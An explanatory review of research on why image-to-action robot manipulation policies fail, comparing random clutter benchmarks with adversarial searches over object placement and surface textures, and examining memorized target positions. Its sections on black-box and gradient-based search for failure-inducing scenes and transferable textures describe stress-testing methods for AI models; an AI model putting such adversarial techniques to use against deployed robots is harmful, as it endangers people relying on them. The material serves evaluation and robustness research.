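# Searching for the object placements and surface textures that make robot manipulation policies fail

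## Image-to-action robot policies and the worst scene for them

A manipulation policy is a learned program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements of a robot arm and gripper. Engineers train these policies mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the program learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Such policies can pick up cups, open drawers and put groceries in a basket, but they can also fail for reasons that look trivial to a person. A soda can in a certain spot, or a cloth with a certain pattern, may send the gripper to the wrong place even though the task involves neither object.

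To study these failures, some researchers place objects at random and count how often the policy fails, while others search a simulator for the arrangement that makes the policy perform worst. It is easy to mistake the failure rate from the first method for the worst case found by the second, or the reverse.

A *scene* is everything set before an attempt starts: the objects present, their positions, orientations and textures, and the lighting. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, in simulation or on a real robot. A *distractor* is an object in the scene that the robot doesn't need to touch to complete the task. *Texture* here means the colors on an object's surface, not its shape.

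### From camera image to arm movement

A policy works in a closed loop. It receives the current images, outputs a short movement, and then receives new images showing where the arm and objects ended up. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the input at time t as o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t], where I_t is the camera images, ℓ_t is the language instruction, and q_t is the robot's readings of its own joints. The output is a "chunk" of H future actions, [a_t, …, a_(t+H−1)], which the arm carries out before starting the next chunk. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used an arm that takes seven numbers per action. Three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it.

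The loop gives the policy a chance to correct itself. If a cup slides a centimeter, the next image shows the cup in its new place. But the policy doesn't always correct itself. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how policies recover from mistakes, describes a robot that missed a black bowl and then carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. Kadam and Parsa also note that most current models work from the present images alone. A distractor that changes the robot's movement at one step can therefore change it again at the next, because it is still in view.

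Most of the policies in this literature are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and fine-tune it on robot demonstrations so that it outputs actions. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model. Two later models, OpenVLA and π0 ("pi-zero"), appear often in work on failures. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, and π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Developers hope that knowledge from the web carries over, so that a robot can find the ketchup without a demonstration for every brand of bottle.

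An irrelevant object can change the output because the whole image goes through the network, and any part of it can affect any of the seven numbers. The design has no step that identifies the objects on the table and discards the irrelevant ones. Imitation training weakens the influence of an irrelevant feature only if the demonstrations show the same movement with many different versions of that feature.

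*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) divides the factors that produce an image into those that matter for the task, u (the target's position, the instruction), and those that do not, v (the viewpoint, the background). The correct action depends only on u, so a policy has learned a shortcut if its output also depends on v. This risk arises when u and v are correlated in the training data.

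They derive a normalized measure of how much v reveals about u for a dataset made of two equal parts that share no values of either factor. The measure equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies (variety, in bits) of each factor within each part. If each part contains one task filmed from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint fully identifies the task. If each factor instead takes four equally likely values within each part, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third.

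The first case is easy to produce on a real robot. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. They also tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot recordings from many laboratories. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three reached for a coke can, as in a task from a different part of the pool.

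This evidence is mostly about viewpoints and backgrounds, so applying it to a single distractor is an inference, though a natural one. *DTP* (2026) provides somewhat more direct evidence. It measured how much attention (the weight a network gives to each patch of the image) several VLA models placed on regions irrelevant to the task, and found that more attention there correlated with more failures. This doesn't establish that the attention caused the failures, since attention may also become unusual after the arm has gone off course.

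### LIBERO and SIMPLER

A search for bad scenes can take hundreds of rollouts for a single task, so researchers run nearly all of these searches in simulation. One of the two most widely used test beds is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 household tasks for a simulated arm and 50 human demonstrations of each. Most later studies use four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In the Spatial suite, for instance, the scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies one by its location.

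LIBERO defines success by a logical formula that combines conditions on the objects, such as On(A, B) or In(A, B). A rollout succeeds as soon as every condition holds, and fails if it reaches a step limit first. The Eva-VLA study took this limit from the maximum step count in each suite's training data. It followed a common protocol of 50 rollouts on each of the ten tasks, or 500 per suite.

Kadam and Parsa list recent models scoring 97% to 98.6% on LIBERO. They also report that when other researchers moved the objects a few centimeters from their training positions, OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to 0%. A newer model, π0.5, scored 38% on one suite.

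Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They took policies trained on real robots and ran them in simulated copies of two real setups, one with a Google robot and one with a small arm called WidowX. They put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, projected photographed surfaces onto the object models, and tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded real motions. The criterion for success depends on the task. To pick up an object, for example, the gripper must grasp the target and lift it.

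Six policies had success rates in simulation that closely tracked their real ones, with an average correlation of 0.924 over the Google robot's tasks (1 would be a perfect straight line). This only partly supports using the simulator to search for worst cases, because the correlation compares policies by their average success. A particular scene that makes a policy fail in the simulator may not make it fail on a real table, and a search tends to find extreme scenes, including those where the simulator is wrong.

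In finer-grained results from Li and colleagues, unfamiliar patterned tabletops lowered success by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while unfamiliar plain colors lowered it by 4% and 2%. This is encouraging for work on textures, but these figures too are averages over many rollouts.

### What counts as a failure

Scores of this kind record where the objects end up. They lump together failures that have little in common.

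In a wrong-target reach, the gripper goes to a distractor instead of the instructed object. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, separated this mistake from a loss of skill. They used ACT, a smaller policy trained for a single task, which succeeded in 99.7% of rollouts when the table was clear. With three distractors of the target's color on the table, it picked the correct object in only 39.2% of rollouts. Once it had the correct object, it lifted it 93.8% of the time and then placed it 95.5% of the time, so the distractors mainly affected which object it reached for.

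A stall is a failure in which the robot stops, oscillates or repeats a movement until time runs out. There is no single way to measure one. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, call a rollout stalled when no subgoal has changed status for 320 steps. *STEP* (2026) flags a "deadlock" when the commanded actions vary by less than a small threshold, a variation that may be too small to overcome joint friction. A gripper that swings back and forth between two cups has stalled by the first definition but not by the second.

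Tao and colleagues restarted two policies from 500 stalled states, and 97% of the continuations made no further progress in another 320 steps. When they replaced the instruction with the correct next step, completion of the next subgoal rose 4.6-fold, a gain of 10.5 percentage points (from roughly 3% to 13%). They conclude that the policies had the skill and needed only to be told the next step. That seems too strong, because most of the stalled rollouts did not complete the next subgoal even with the right instruction.

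A collision, unlike a stall, can happen in a successful rollout. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) counts a task as done even if the arm struck a distractor, and reports collision-free successes separately. In its cluttered scenes, the VLA model CogACT completed 48% of tasks, but only about 10% without touching a distractor. Whether every touch should count is debatable. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot may have to push things aside to reach its target, and prefers to count consequences, such as dropped objects.

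Finally, in a failed grasp, the gripper reaches the right object but does not get hold of it. This is common and can happen even when nothing else is on the table. *ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures from 2,700 rollouts on real robots. Over 90% were poor execution on the correct object, choosing the wrong object, or timeouts.

Labels like these can be misleading. In the real-robot trials of *ProgVLA* (2026), 8 of 32 failures were timeouts caused by a gripper that did not open in time rather than by distractors. Another 10 came from objects that blocked the arm's path.

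The searcher has to choose which of these outcomes to reward, and a scene that reliably causes collisions may not cause stalls. Many studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of rollouts with the chosen outcome. These rates are comparable only if they measure the same outcome.

### The average scene and the worst one

Let F(x) be the probability that the policy fails in scene x. F is a probability because the same policy can succeed in one run of a scene and fail in another. Some policies use random numbers to generate their actions, and simulators do not always produce identical results when a run is repeated. When Rasouli, Wu and colleagues reran the winning policy of a household-robot competition with its published weights and random seeds, its scores on some tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27%.

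Two quantities follow from F:

- The *average-case failure rate* is the mean of F over a stated distribution of scenes. If scene x comes up with probability p(x), it equals the sum of p(x)·F(x) over all scenes.
- The *worst-case failure rate* is the maximum of F(x) over all feasible scenes in a stated set.

A *feasible* scene is a physically possible one in which a competent robot could still do the task as instructed. Without this condition, the worst-case failure rate would always be 100% and would not measure the policy's quality, since even a perfect policy fails when a heavy box covers the cup.

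Most infeasible scenes are less obvious than the box. A row of tall jars may block every path from the arm to the target. A second red cup may make "pick up the red cup" ambiguous. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli and colleagues discarded scenes that hid more than half of the target or left no way to grasp it. They also kept a gap around the target and excluded distractors that would make the instruction ambiguous. These rules remove the clear cases, but they do not prove that every remaining scene is feasible. A more convincing test would be to have a person steer the same arm through the task in the exact scene that the search found.

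A small invented example shows how far apart the two rates can be. A distractor can stand in any one of 100 cells on a table. In 96 of the cells the policy fails 10% of the time, and in the other four it fails 90% of the time. If every cell is equally likely, the average-case failure rate is

(96 × 10% + 4 × 90%) / 100 = 13.2%.

The worst case is 90%. Now suppose a tester tries 20 different cells at random. The chance of missing all four bad ones is

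(80 × 79 × 78 × 77) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 40%.

An unlucky tester would estimate about 10%, close enough to the true average that nothing would seem wrong. The average is correct here, but it is a poor way to detect four bad cells.

Besides the policy, the average-case failure rate depends on the distribution of distractor placements, and the worst-case rate depends on the set of placements considered. Either rate is hard to interpret without that information. Suppose the four bad cells lie next to the sink, and the people in the house leave the distractor there half the time. The average-case rate rises to 50%, while the worst case stays at 90%. If a shelf covers those four cells so that nothing can stand there, both rates drop to 10%. If the tester divides the table more finely, a spot may turn up where the policy fails every time.

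A single failure also isn't enough to identify a bad cell. If the policy is run once in each of the 100 cells, about 13 rollouts will fail, but only three or four of those failures will come from the bad cells. The rest will be chance failures in ordinary cells, so reporting every cell with a failure as a "100% failure" scene would be wrong for most of them. Rerunning each of these cells, say ten times, would help identify the bad ones, because a bad cell will fail about nine times and an ordinary one about once.

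Even a well-confirmed result gives only a lower bound on how badly the policy can fail, because the search may have missed a worse scene. For the same reason, a search that finds no failures does not show that none exist.

Real failures may well be distributed like those in the example. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) argue that failures are sparse and clustered, so random sampling can understate the risk. The failure rate they report is the share of executed scenes that fail, and their method steers toward scenes where failure is likely. The rate is therefore a good measure of how well the search works, but it would be far too high as an estimate of the average case, and it does not measure the worst case either.

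### Searching with and without gradients

Maximizing F requires a way to move from one scene to a worse one. The available methods depend on access to the policy.

In a *black-box search*, the searcher can run the policy and observe its actions or outcomes, but cannot see its weights or gradients. The searcher proposes some scenes, runs the policy in them, scores the results, and uses the scores to propose the next scenes. Testing each scene takes at least one rollout, so the method works best when a few numbers describe the scene.

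Placement suits search well because an object's position on a table takes only two numbers, or three if the object can also turn. With ten values for each number, that makes 100 or 1,000 possible placements. The searches in Eva-VLA are similarly small, with two numbers for where a picture lies on the table, three for an object's rotation, and four for a light. The optimizer, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, tries 10 settings in each of 50 rounds.

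Textures are harder to search by trial. Even a small texture of 64 by 64 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 12,288 numbers. Testing how each one affects the policy would take thousands of runs before the search could take its first step. *White-box optimization* avoids this by using gradients computed through the policy's network. One backward pass computes how a small change in each number would affect the chosen measure of error. The optimizer then adjusts all the numbers at once to increase the error, and repeats.

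White-box search is efficient, but it requires the policy's weights, which are available for an open model such as OpenVLA but usually not for a company's private one. It also requires gradients through every step from texture to image to action. The gradient typically stops at the action because most simulators do not supply gradients through their physics. White-box methods therefore tend to maximize the error in the actions, which does not guarantee that the task will fail.

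Liu and colleagues observe in Eva-VLA that different sequences of actions can complete the same task, so a large change in the robot's movement may be harmless. Their black-box score therefore adds a large bonus whenever the task fails.

Gradients also work poorly for choosing object placements. Moving a can slightly across a table can suddenly make it block part of another object from view or collide with it, and a local gradient doesn't capture such abrupt changes.

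Pairing placement with black-box search and texture with white-box optimization is convenient but not necessary. A texture can be described by a few numbers, such as a hue and a stripe width, and those can be searched without gradients. Eva-VLA goes further by using fixed pictures, namely barcodes, QR codes and everyday images, and searching only for where on the table to put them. This gives up much of the freedom of a fully optimized texture, but the pictures could plausibly be found on a table, whereas Liu and colleagues describe an earlier white-box patch as easy for people to notice.

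Someone without access to a policy's weights can also optimize a texture on an open model and then try it on the closed one. If the texture makes the closed model fail too, researchers call this *transfer*. They use the same word when a scene found in simulation also makes a real robot fail.

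## Random clutter and its average cost

In *Distracted Robot* (November 2025), Rasouli and colleagues measured how often policies fail when ordinary objects are placed at random around the target. The results are average-case rates, because neither the objects nor their positions were chosen to make the policies fail.

### 6,000 random tabletops

Rasouli and colleagues started with six SIMPLER tasks: lifting a coke can, moving one object near another, stacking cubes, and putting a spoon, a carrot or an eggplant in its place. They added between 1 and 12 distractors to the scenes from a set of 61 household objects. A program placed the distractors at random within the robot's working area, following the spacing and visibility rules described earlier. Only the number, identity and position of the distractors varied. The lighting and background stayed fixed, and the distractors kept their original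 surfaces.

Before running any policy, they gave each scene a clutter score, sorted the scenes into bins by score, and drew equally from every bin. In the resulting 6,000 scenes, dense clutter is about as common as sparse clutter. The averages below depend on this mixture, which few kitchens match.

| Policy | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without a collision | Scenes with a collision |
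|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% |
| OpenVLA (Google robot only) | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 59.0% |
| Octo (WidowX only) | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 86.7% |

CogACT and π0 lost about a third of their original success, and SpatialVLA lost more than half. OpenVLA and Octo each ran on only some of the tasks, so their rows can't be compared with the other three.

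Rasouli and colleagues also report success with and without visual occlusion of the target. CogACT has 34.8% without occlusion and 13.2% with it, which add up to its total of 48.0%. The two numbers also add up to the total for π0 (34.6% and 12.4%) and, up to rounding, for SpatialVLA (16.9% and 7.2%). Each column therefore gives successes as a share of all scenes, so the columns alone don't show whether occlusion hurts. The success rate within each group depends on how many scenes had an occluded target. If half of them did, CogACT succeeded in 70% of the clear scenes and 26% of the occluded ones. If only a quarter did, the rates are 46% and 53%, and occlusion would seem to help.

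Plotting success against the fraction of the target that is hidden gives better evidence. Success drops steeply until about 20% of the target is hidden, then levels off for most policies, though SpatialVLA falls to zero at the highest level of occlusion.

### The clutter score

The score builds on feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision. As *Can Peripheral Representations Improve Clutter Metrics on Complex Scenes?* (2016) describes it, a program computes maps of color, edge orientation and local contrast at several scales, then combines them into a clutter value for each pixel and one for the whole image. The values reflect the covariances of these features, or how widely they vary. Six matching white mugs have similar colors and edges, so replacing them with six different groceries should raise the score even though the number of objects stays the same.

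A jar hidden behind a cereal box adds nothing to the robot's camera view but can still block its arm. Rasouli and colleagues therefore combine the scores of the robot's own view and a view from above into a measure they call dual-view feature congestion (DvFC).

Success generally fell as DvFC rose, but the pattern varied by model. The success rates of CogACT and π0 fell at first, held roughly steady through the middle of the range, and fell again at the end. SpatialVLA's success rate dropped quickly and reached its minimum about halfway through the range. When scenes are grouped by number of distractors instead, success stops falling after about five distractors.

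The DvFC score is a reasonable way to ensure that a test includes both sparse and dense scenes, but it is less useful for finding the worst scene. It is computed from images alone, so it doesn't account for which object the instruction names as the target. If the target is a spoon, a screwdriver beside it could produce about the same score as an equally colorful toy in the same spot, even though the gripper may be far more likely to move toward the screwdriver.

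### Collisions, wrong targets and stalls

Most rollouts included a collision, counting any contact with a distractor. In the 12.8% of scenes where CogACT touched no distractors, it succeeded about 80% of the time (10.2 of the 12.8 percentage points). When it touched one, it succeeded 43% of the time. Contact may cause some of this difference, but scenes with one object in a far corner are also easier in other ways.

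SpatialVLA completed half as many tasks as π0 but collided less often, so the two completed nearly the same number without a collision.

Rasouli and colleagues classified each failed rollout by whether the robot failed to reach the target, failed to grasp it, or failed afterward. CogACT was better at reaching the right object but worse at grasping it. π0 grasped well but more often failed to finish the task. When π0 did not reach the target, its gripper sometimes came no closer than half a meter, which they take as a sign that π0 had confused the target with another object. That is plausible, but the gripper would also stay far away if it stalled early.

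Their examples include clear wrong-target reaches. One robot grasped a screwdriver instead of a spoon. Another was told to fetch a can of 7UP, which is green and round, but took a can of Spam, which is blue and box-shaped. Another robot stalled, repeatedly grasping and releasing a Pepsi can without lifting it. In another example, the arm passed over the 7UP can and never reached for it. There are no separate counts of wrong-target reaches and stalls, so these examples don't establish how common either failure is.

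### 216 real scenes

Rasouli and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a real arm, a UR5e, using only π0. They first fine-tuned it on 42 demonstrations of each of four skills, all without distractors. The test scenes had 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors, with nine arrangements for each skill and number of distractors, giving 216 scenes, 36 of them without distractors.

The policy succeeded in 47% of the test scenes, and in 33% of all scenes it succeeded without a collision. Success again fell as the clutter score rose, though unevenly. The unevenness means little because the eight bins average about 27 scenes each, so chance alone can easily shift a bin's success rate by 10 percentage points. The policy sometimes reached for the wrong object even with only one distractor on the table.

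Collisions occurred in 38% of scenes with the real robot, compared with 84% in simulation. The real robot had a larger workspace and the objects stood farther apart, which could explain the difference without any fault in the simulator.

### Different policies, different bad scenes

π0 and CogACT have nearly the same average but often succeed in different scenes. Rasouli and colleagues report that CogACT shares about 45% of its successes with π0, and that at least one of the three main policies succeeds in about 67% of scenes.

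These figures are inconsistent as worded. If 45% of CogACT's successes were shared with π0, both policies would succeed in 21.6% of scenes. Together, they would then solve 47.0 + 48.0 − 21.6 = 73.4% of scenes, which is more than all three policies reportedly solve. The diagram's caption defines the numbers as percentages of the policies' combined successes, which may explain the inconsistency. On that reading, π0 and CogACT both succeed in about 30% of scenes (45% of 67%), which is 63% of CogACT's successes.

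The two policies' results differ less than it first appears, but still substantially. CogACT fails in 52% of scenes, and π0 succeeds in about a third of those. Because one policy often succeeds where another fails, a search run on CogACT could return scenes from which we learn little about π0.

Some scenes are also harder than others for both policies. If the two policies' results were unrelated, both would succeed in 0.47 × 0.48 = 22.6% of scenes, fewer than the 30% estimated here. Clutter may not explain all of the difference, because the tasks also vary in difficulty, and every policy did best at lifting the coke can.

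Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested directly whether the same scenes are difficult for different policies. They ran three newer policies, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero, in 1,000 simulated scenes where distractors surround the object to be picked up. If the policies' results were unrelated, all three would be expected to succeed in 5.5 scenes, but they did so in 38. Guru and colleagues conclude that difficulty is shared across quite different designs, and they suspect the cause is the policies' common training data, in which few scenes have many objects close to the target.

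That is strong evidence that the policies' failures are related, but the policies are not interchangeable. π0.5 succeeded in about 141 of the scenes, and in most of these at least one of the other two policies failed. The scenes also differed in room, target, camera position and robot position, any of which could make a scene hard for all three policies.

### What one rollout says about a scene

Some of the disagreement between π0 and CogACT may be due to chance. Rasouli and colleagues report no repeated rollouts, so each policy presumably tried each scene once. A policy with a 50% chance of success in every scene would repeat only about half of its successes on a second run. Without rerunning the same policy as a baseline, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the scenes.

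For estimating an average, one rollout per scene is a good design. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, show why. Suppose a tester samples K scenes and makes J attempts in each. The variance of the measured average is

(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² is the variance of the true success rate from scene to scene, and B is the variance due to chance within a scene. More attempts per scene reduce only the B term, while more scenes reduce both. With 6,000 scenes and one attempt in each, CogACT's 48% has a standard error of only about 0.6 percentage points.

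Small samples of scenes can give misleading results. Gläßer and colleagues had two real robots, Spot and Stretch, open drawers in randomly assembled shelves. Spot did better overall, but its success rate ranged from 65% to 100% depending on which few shelf layouts they counted. Stretch scored 71% on one selection, higher than Spot on its worst.

However, one rollout is nearly useless for judging a single scene. CogACT might fail 52% of the time in every scene, or it might always fail in 52% of the scenes and never in the others. Its 6,000 rollouts, one per scene, would look the same either way, but the failure rate in the worst scene would be 52% in the first case and 100% in the second. The overlap with π0 counts against the first possibility, because two policies would not succeed together more often than chance if all scenes were equally hard. The overlap still doesn't show how often CogACT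 fails in its worst scene.

If a policy fails in a single attempt at a scene, its failure probability there could be anything above 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten failures in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74%. Even then, clutter might not be the cause, because CogACT failed in 26% of the original scenes, half its failure rate in clutter. A tester would also need to remove the distractors and run the same scene again.

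In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), Diffusion Policy, an imitation-trained policy that samples its movements at random, succeeded 31% of the time on average and 48% of the time when the best of several samples counted. Some failures were therefore unlucky samples from a policy that could do the task. The starting situations must also have differed in difficulty, because if they had all been equally hard, the best of just two independent attempts would have succeeded 52% of the time.

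The same caution applies to lists of "hard" scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks by how many of four policies solved each one, and the hardest grade contains those that none solved. According to *DIVA* (2026), the usual protocol for this benchmark runs each variant once. If the grading also used single runs, a scene that each policy solves 40% of the time would have a 13% chance of landing in the hardest grade.

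### Earlier and later averages

Before *Distracted Robot*, *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; work dating from 2024) generated 18,604 random scenes for four tasks and tested seven policies from 2022 to 2024. To test clutter, it placed zero to four distractors at random, with 100 scenes for each combination of task and number of distractors. Average success at picking up an object fell from 17.3% with no distractors to 8.3% with four. The robots grasped the correct object in 199 of 700 rollouts with no distractors and in 107 of 700 with four. On the two hardest tasks, the policies nearly always failed even without distractors, so clutter could hardly lower their success rates.

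Wang and colleagues also compared distractors that resembled the target, such as other brands of soda can, with ones that did not, and concluded that similarity has little impact. Their evidence is weak because, although they found no statistically significant difference, success rates were so low that the test could easily have missed a real one. Chavan and colleagues' result with distractors of the target's color, described earlier, suggests that similarity does matter.

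The drop in success rate caused by clutter varies widely across later benchmarks, largely because they use different distractors and differently trained policies. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), the success rates of earlier VLA models fell from at least 80% to below 10% as distractors were added. Those distractors came from the eight objects used in training, so the policies may have learned to reach for them.

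*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect, even though it deliberately placed 6 to 15 objects in the space a successful arm movement passes through. Across 80 two-armed tasks, the success rate fell from 60% to 47% for π0, from 50% to 40% for X-VLA, and from 70% to 61% for π0.5. The ranking of the policies did not change. All three had trained on demonstrations, half of which contained clutter, and this probably reduced the drop. As in *Distracted Robot*, the first handful of objects caused most of the decline, with little further decline between 6 and 15.

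Li and colleagues also used a narrower definition of a collision, which requires moving another object by more than a centimeter, turning it noticeably, or pressing hard on furniture. Under this definition, clutter still raised π0's collision rate from 15% to 45%, so harmless touches don't fully explain the high rates in *Distracted Robot*.

In Guru and colleagues' scenes, success fell by more than half when the number of nearby distractors rose from zero to five or more. They sorted the failures in a sample of 200 scenes and found that reaching for the wrong target accounted for almost all of the drop. The evidence that these scenes were feasible is also stronger than for most, because a planning program with full knowledge of the scene had completed the task in every one. This shows that the task was physically possible, but not that the robot's cameras captured enough information to do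 it.

Fei and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar objects to LIBERO scenes only marginally lowered the success of π0 and several other policies, while moving the target lowered it much more. Another of their experiments suggests that these policies memorize where to reach, although the researchers first took the small drop as a sign that the policies focus on the right object. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots usually still went for the original target. A policy that has memorized where to reach can ignore random clutter as long as the clutter stays out of that spot.

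## A distractor where the target usually stands

A policy that reaches for a memorized target position should do badly when a different object stands there. *LIBERO-VPro* (September 2026), a benchmark, tests this along with five other ways of placing a distractor. It sets every placement in advance by a rule and does not search for scenes that make the policy fail. The tests vary which object is added and where it stands, but they do not optimize textures.

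### Six kinds of distractor

Four kinds of distractor resemble the target in category, color, shape or affordance (what a robot can do with the object). A fifth stands at the target's original position, and the sixth blocks the path the arm normally takes.

All six policies learned from the standard LIBERO demonstrations. Three are the VLA models π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method). The other three, FastWAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. For each kind of distractor, each policy attempted each of LIBERO's 40 tasks ten times from different initial configurations, which gives 400 rollouts per policy. The table gives success rates for five of the policies.

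| Policy | Normal scene | Four kinds of lookalike | Distractor at the target's usual place | Distractor across the usual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 80–93% | 4.25% | 31.75% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 88–94% | 22.25% | 36.00% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 92–95% | 4.75% | 38.50% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 87–93% | 8.00% | 47.50% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 89–94% | 14.50% | 34.75% |

π0 started lower, at 92.5%, and did worst of all with a blocked path, at 25.25%.

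The largest drop in the table caused by a lookalike is 17 points, for OpenVLA-OFT with a distractor from the target's category. Some of that drop may come from ambiguous instructions rather than the policy. Placing an object where the target usually stands causes a far larger drop for every policy in the table.

Success rates don't show where the gripper went, so for three kinds of distractor *LIBERO-VPro* also sorts the rollouts by whether the gripper touched the target, the distractor, both or neither. With distractors of the target's color or shape, the gripper more often still went to the target. With a distractor at the target's usual place, the gripper touched only the distractor in many more rollouts. In many of these failures the gripper probably reached for the wrong object, although a touch can be accidental.

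The lookalike results don't show that the policies are good at recognizing the target. In another test from the same benchmark, a mask hid between a quarter and all of the target in the camera images during various stretches of the rollout. Average success stayed between 81% and 93%. A policy that doesn't need to see its target is unlikely to confuse it with a similar object. Lookalikes can matter for other policies, as they did for ACT in Chavan and colleagues' tests.

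### Ten trials per condition on a real arm

The benchmark's designers repeated the same-place test on a real Franka Research 3 arm with π0.5 and LaWAM. The two tasks were picking up and placing an object, and moving a box from one side to the other. Each policy had ten trials per task and condition.

In normal scenes, π0.5 succeeded in all 20 trials and LaWAM in 16 of 20. With a distractor at the target's usual place, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 20 trials and LaWAM in none.

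The drop is too large to be chance, even with only ten trials. A bigger limitation is that only two tasks were tested, which is weak evidence of how common the problem is on real robots. There is also no count of how many of the 39 failures ended at the distractor. In one published example, LaWAM simply missed the object.

### Remembered places

LIBERO-VPro's explanation is that the policies have learned where the target usually is and go there. In each LIBERO task, the target is in nearly the same place in every demonstration, so a policy can imitate the demonstrations well without locating the target in the image.

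Zhou, Xu and colleagues had already found signs of this in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025). The arm followed nearly the same path after they moved the target, replaced it with an unrelated object, or removed it. Removing the target gave the strongest evidence, because the arm still went to the usual spot with nothing there to attract it. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies rely on rote memorization. However, these are single trajectories, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that describes the same behavior, cautions that such observations do not by themselves establish memorization.

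Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. In five LIBERO tasks, they swapped the target with another object and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and three other policies first closed the gripper at the target's old place in 796 of 800 rollouts. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200, and closed on the moved target in 42.

They then kept the scene unchanged but asked the policies for a different object in it. In 197 of 200 rollouts, π0 went to where that object had stood during training, although the object was now somewhere else. OpenVLA-OFT went to the place of the scene's original target in all 100 rollouts, despite the new instruction. Both policies rely on places learned in training, but π0 selects the place from the instruction and OpenVLA-OFT selects it from the scene's appearance.

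π0.5 is a more complicated case. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the network's attention from the object's name followed it to the new position, while the arm mostly went to the old one. The instruction can affect π0.5's actions by two routes. On one, the parts of the network that represent the image take in the instruction, and the part that generates actions then reads them. On the other, the action generator reads the instruction directly. Blocking the route through the image reduced first closes on the moved target from 29 of 200 rollouts to none (by a stricter count than the one that gave 42). Blocking the direct route raised them to 64, and raised completed tasks from 15 to 81.

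Blocking the direct route did almost no harm in the original scenes, where the gripper still closed on the target in 199 of 200 rollouts. The direct route therefore seems to carry the target's remembered place, which helps or does no harm until someone moves the target. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because with both routes blocked, the gripper still closed at the old place in 86 of 200 rollouts. The familiar scene or the object now in that spot may draw it there.

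### The missing control

In the real-robot test, the experimenters moved the target nearby and put a distractor in its original position. A policy that can't find a moved target would fail even if that position were empty, so a failure alone doesn't show that the distractor caused it.

The simulated version has the same problem. LIBERO-VPro describes placing a competing object at the target's original position, so the target must have been moved as well. The benchmark reports no condition, in simulation or on the real arm, where the target is moved and its original position is left empty.

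Let S₀ be the success rate with the target in its usual place, S₁ the rate with the target moved and the old place empty, and S₂ the rate with the target moved and a distractor in the old place. Then

S₀ − S₂ = (S₀ − S₁) + (S₁ − S₂).

The first bracket is the effect of moving the target, and the second is the distractor's own effect. LIBERO-VPro measures only S₀ and S₂. LIBERO-PRO doesn't measure S₁ for the ten tasks of its Object suite either, because its position test there swaps the target with another object.

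Zhang and colleagues did run the control, in simulation. They moved a bowl, a box of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each and left the old places empty, with ten rollouts per position. OpenVLA-OFT had succeeded in 29 of 30 rollouts with these objects in their usual places. After the move, it succeeded in 0 of 180. Moving the target was enough to make every rollout fail, so adding a distractor could not have lowered the success rate further.

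For π0.5, the result depends on distance:

| Distance moved, old place empty | Gripper first closed on the target | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Not moved | 100% | 100% |
| Under 20 cm | 100% | 47.5% |
| 20–30 cm | 55% | 57.5% |
| Over 30 cm | 24% | 6% |

Across all 180 rollouts with a moved target, π0.5 completed the task 27% of the time. That is close to its 22.25% in LIBERO-VPro, where the target was moved and a distractor stood in its old place. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks and distances differ, but moving the target could account for most of the drop in LIBERO-VPro.

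LIBERO-Pro2.0 also moves the target in a separate condition. On two LIBERO-Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 33% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. The effect of moving the target evidently varies considerably with the task and the new position, so a control is useful only if the target is in exactly the same position with and without the distractor.

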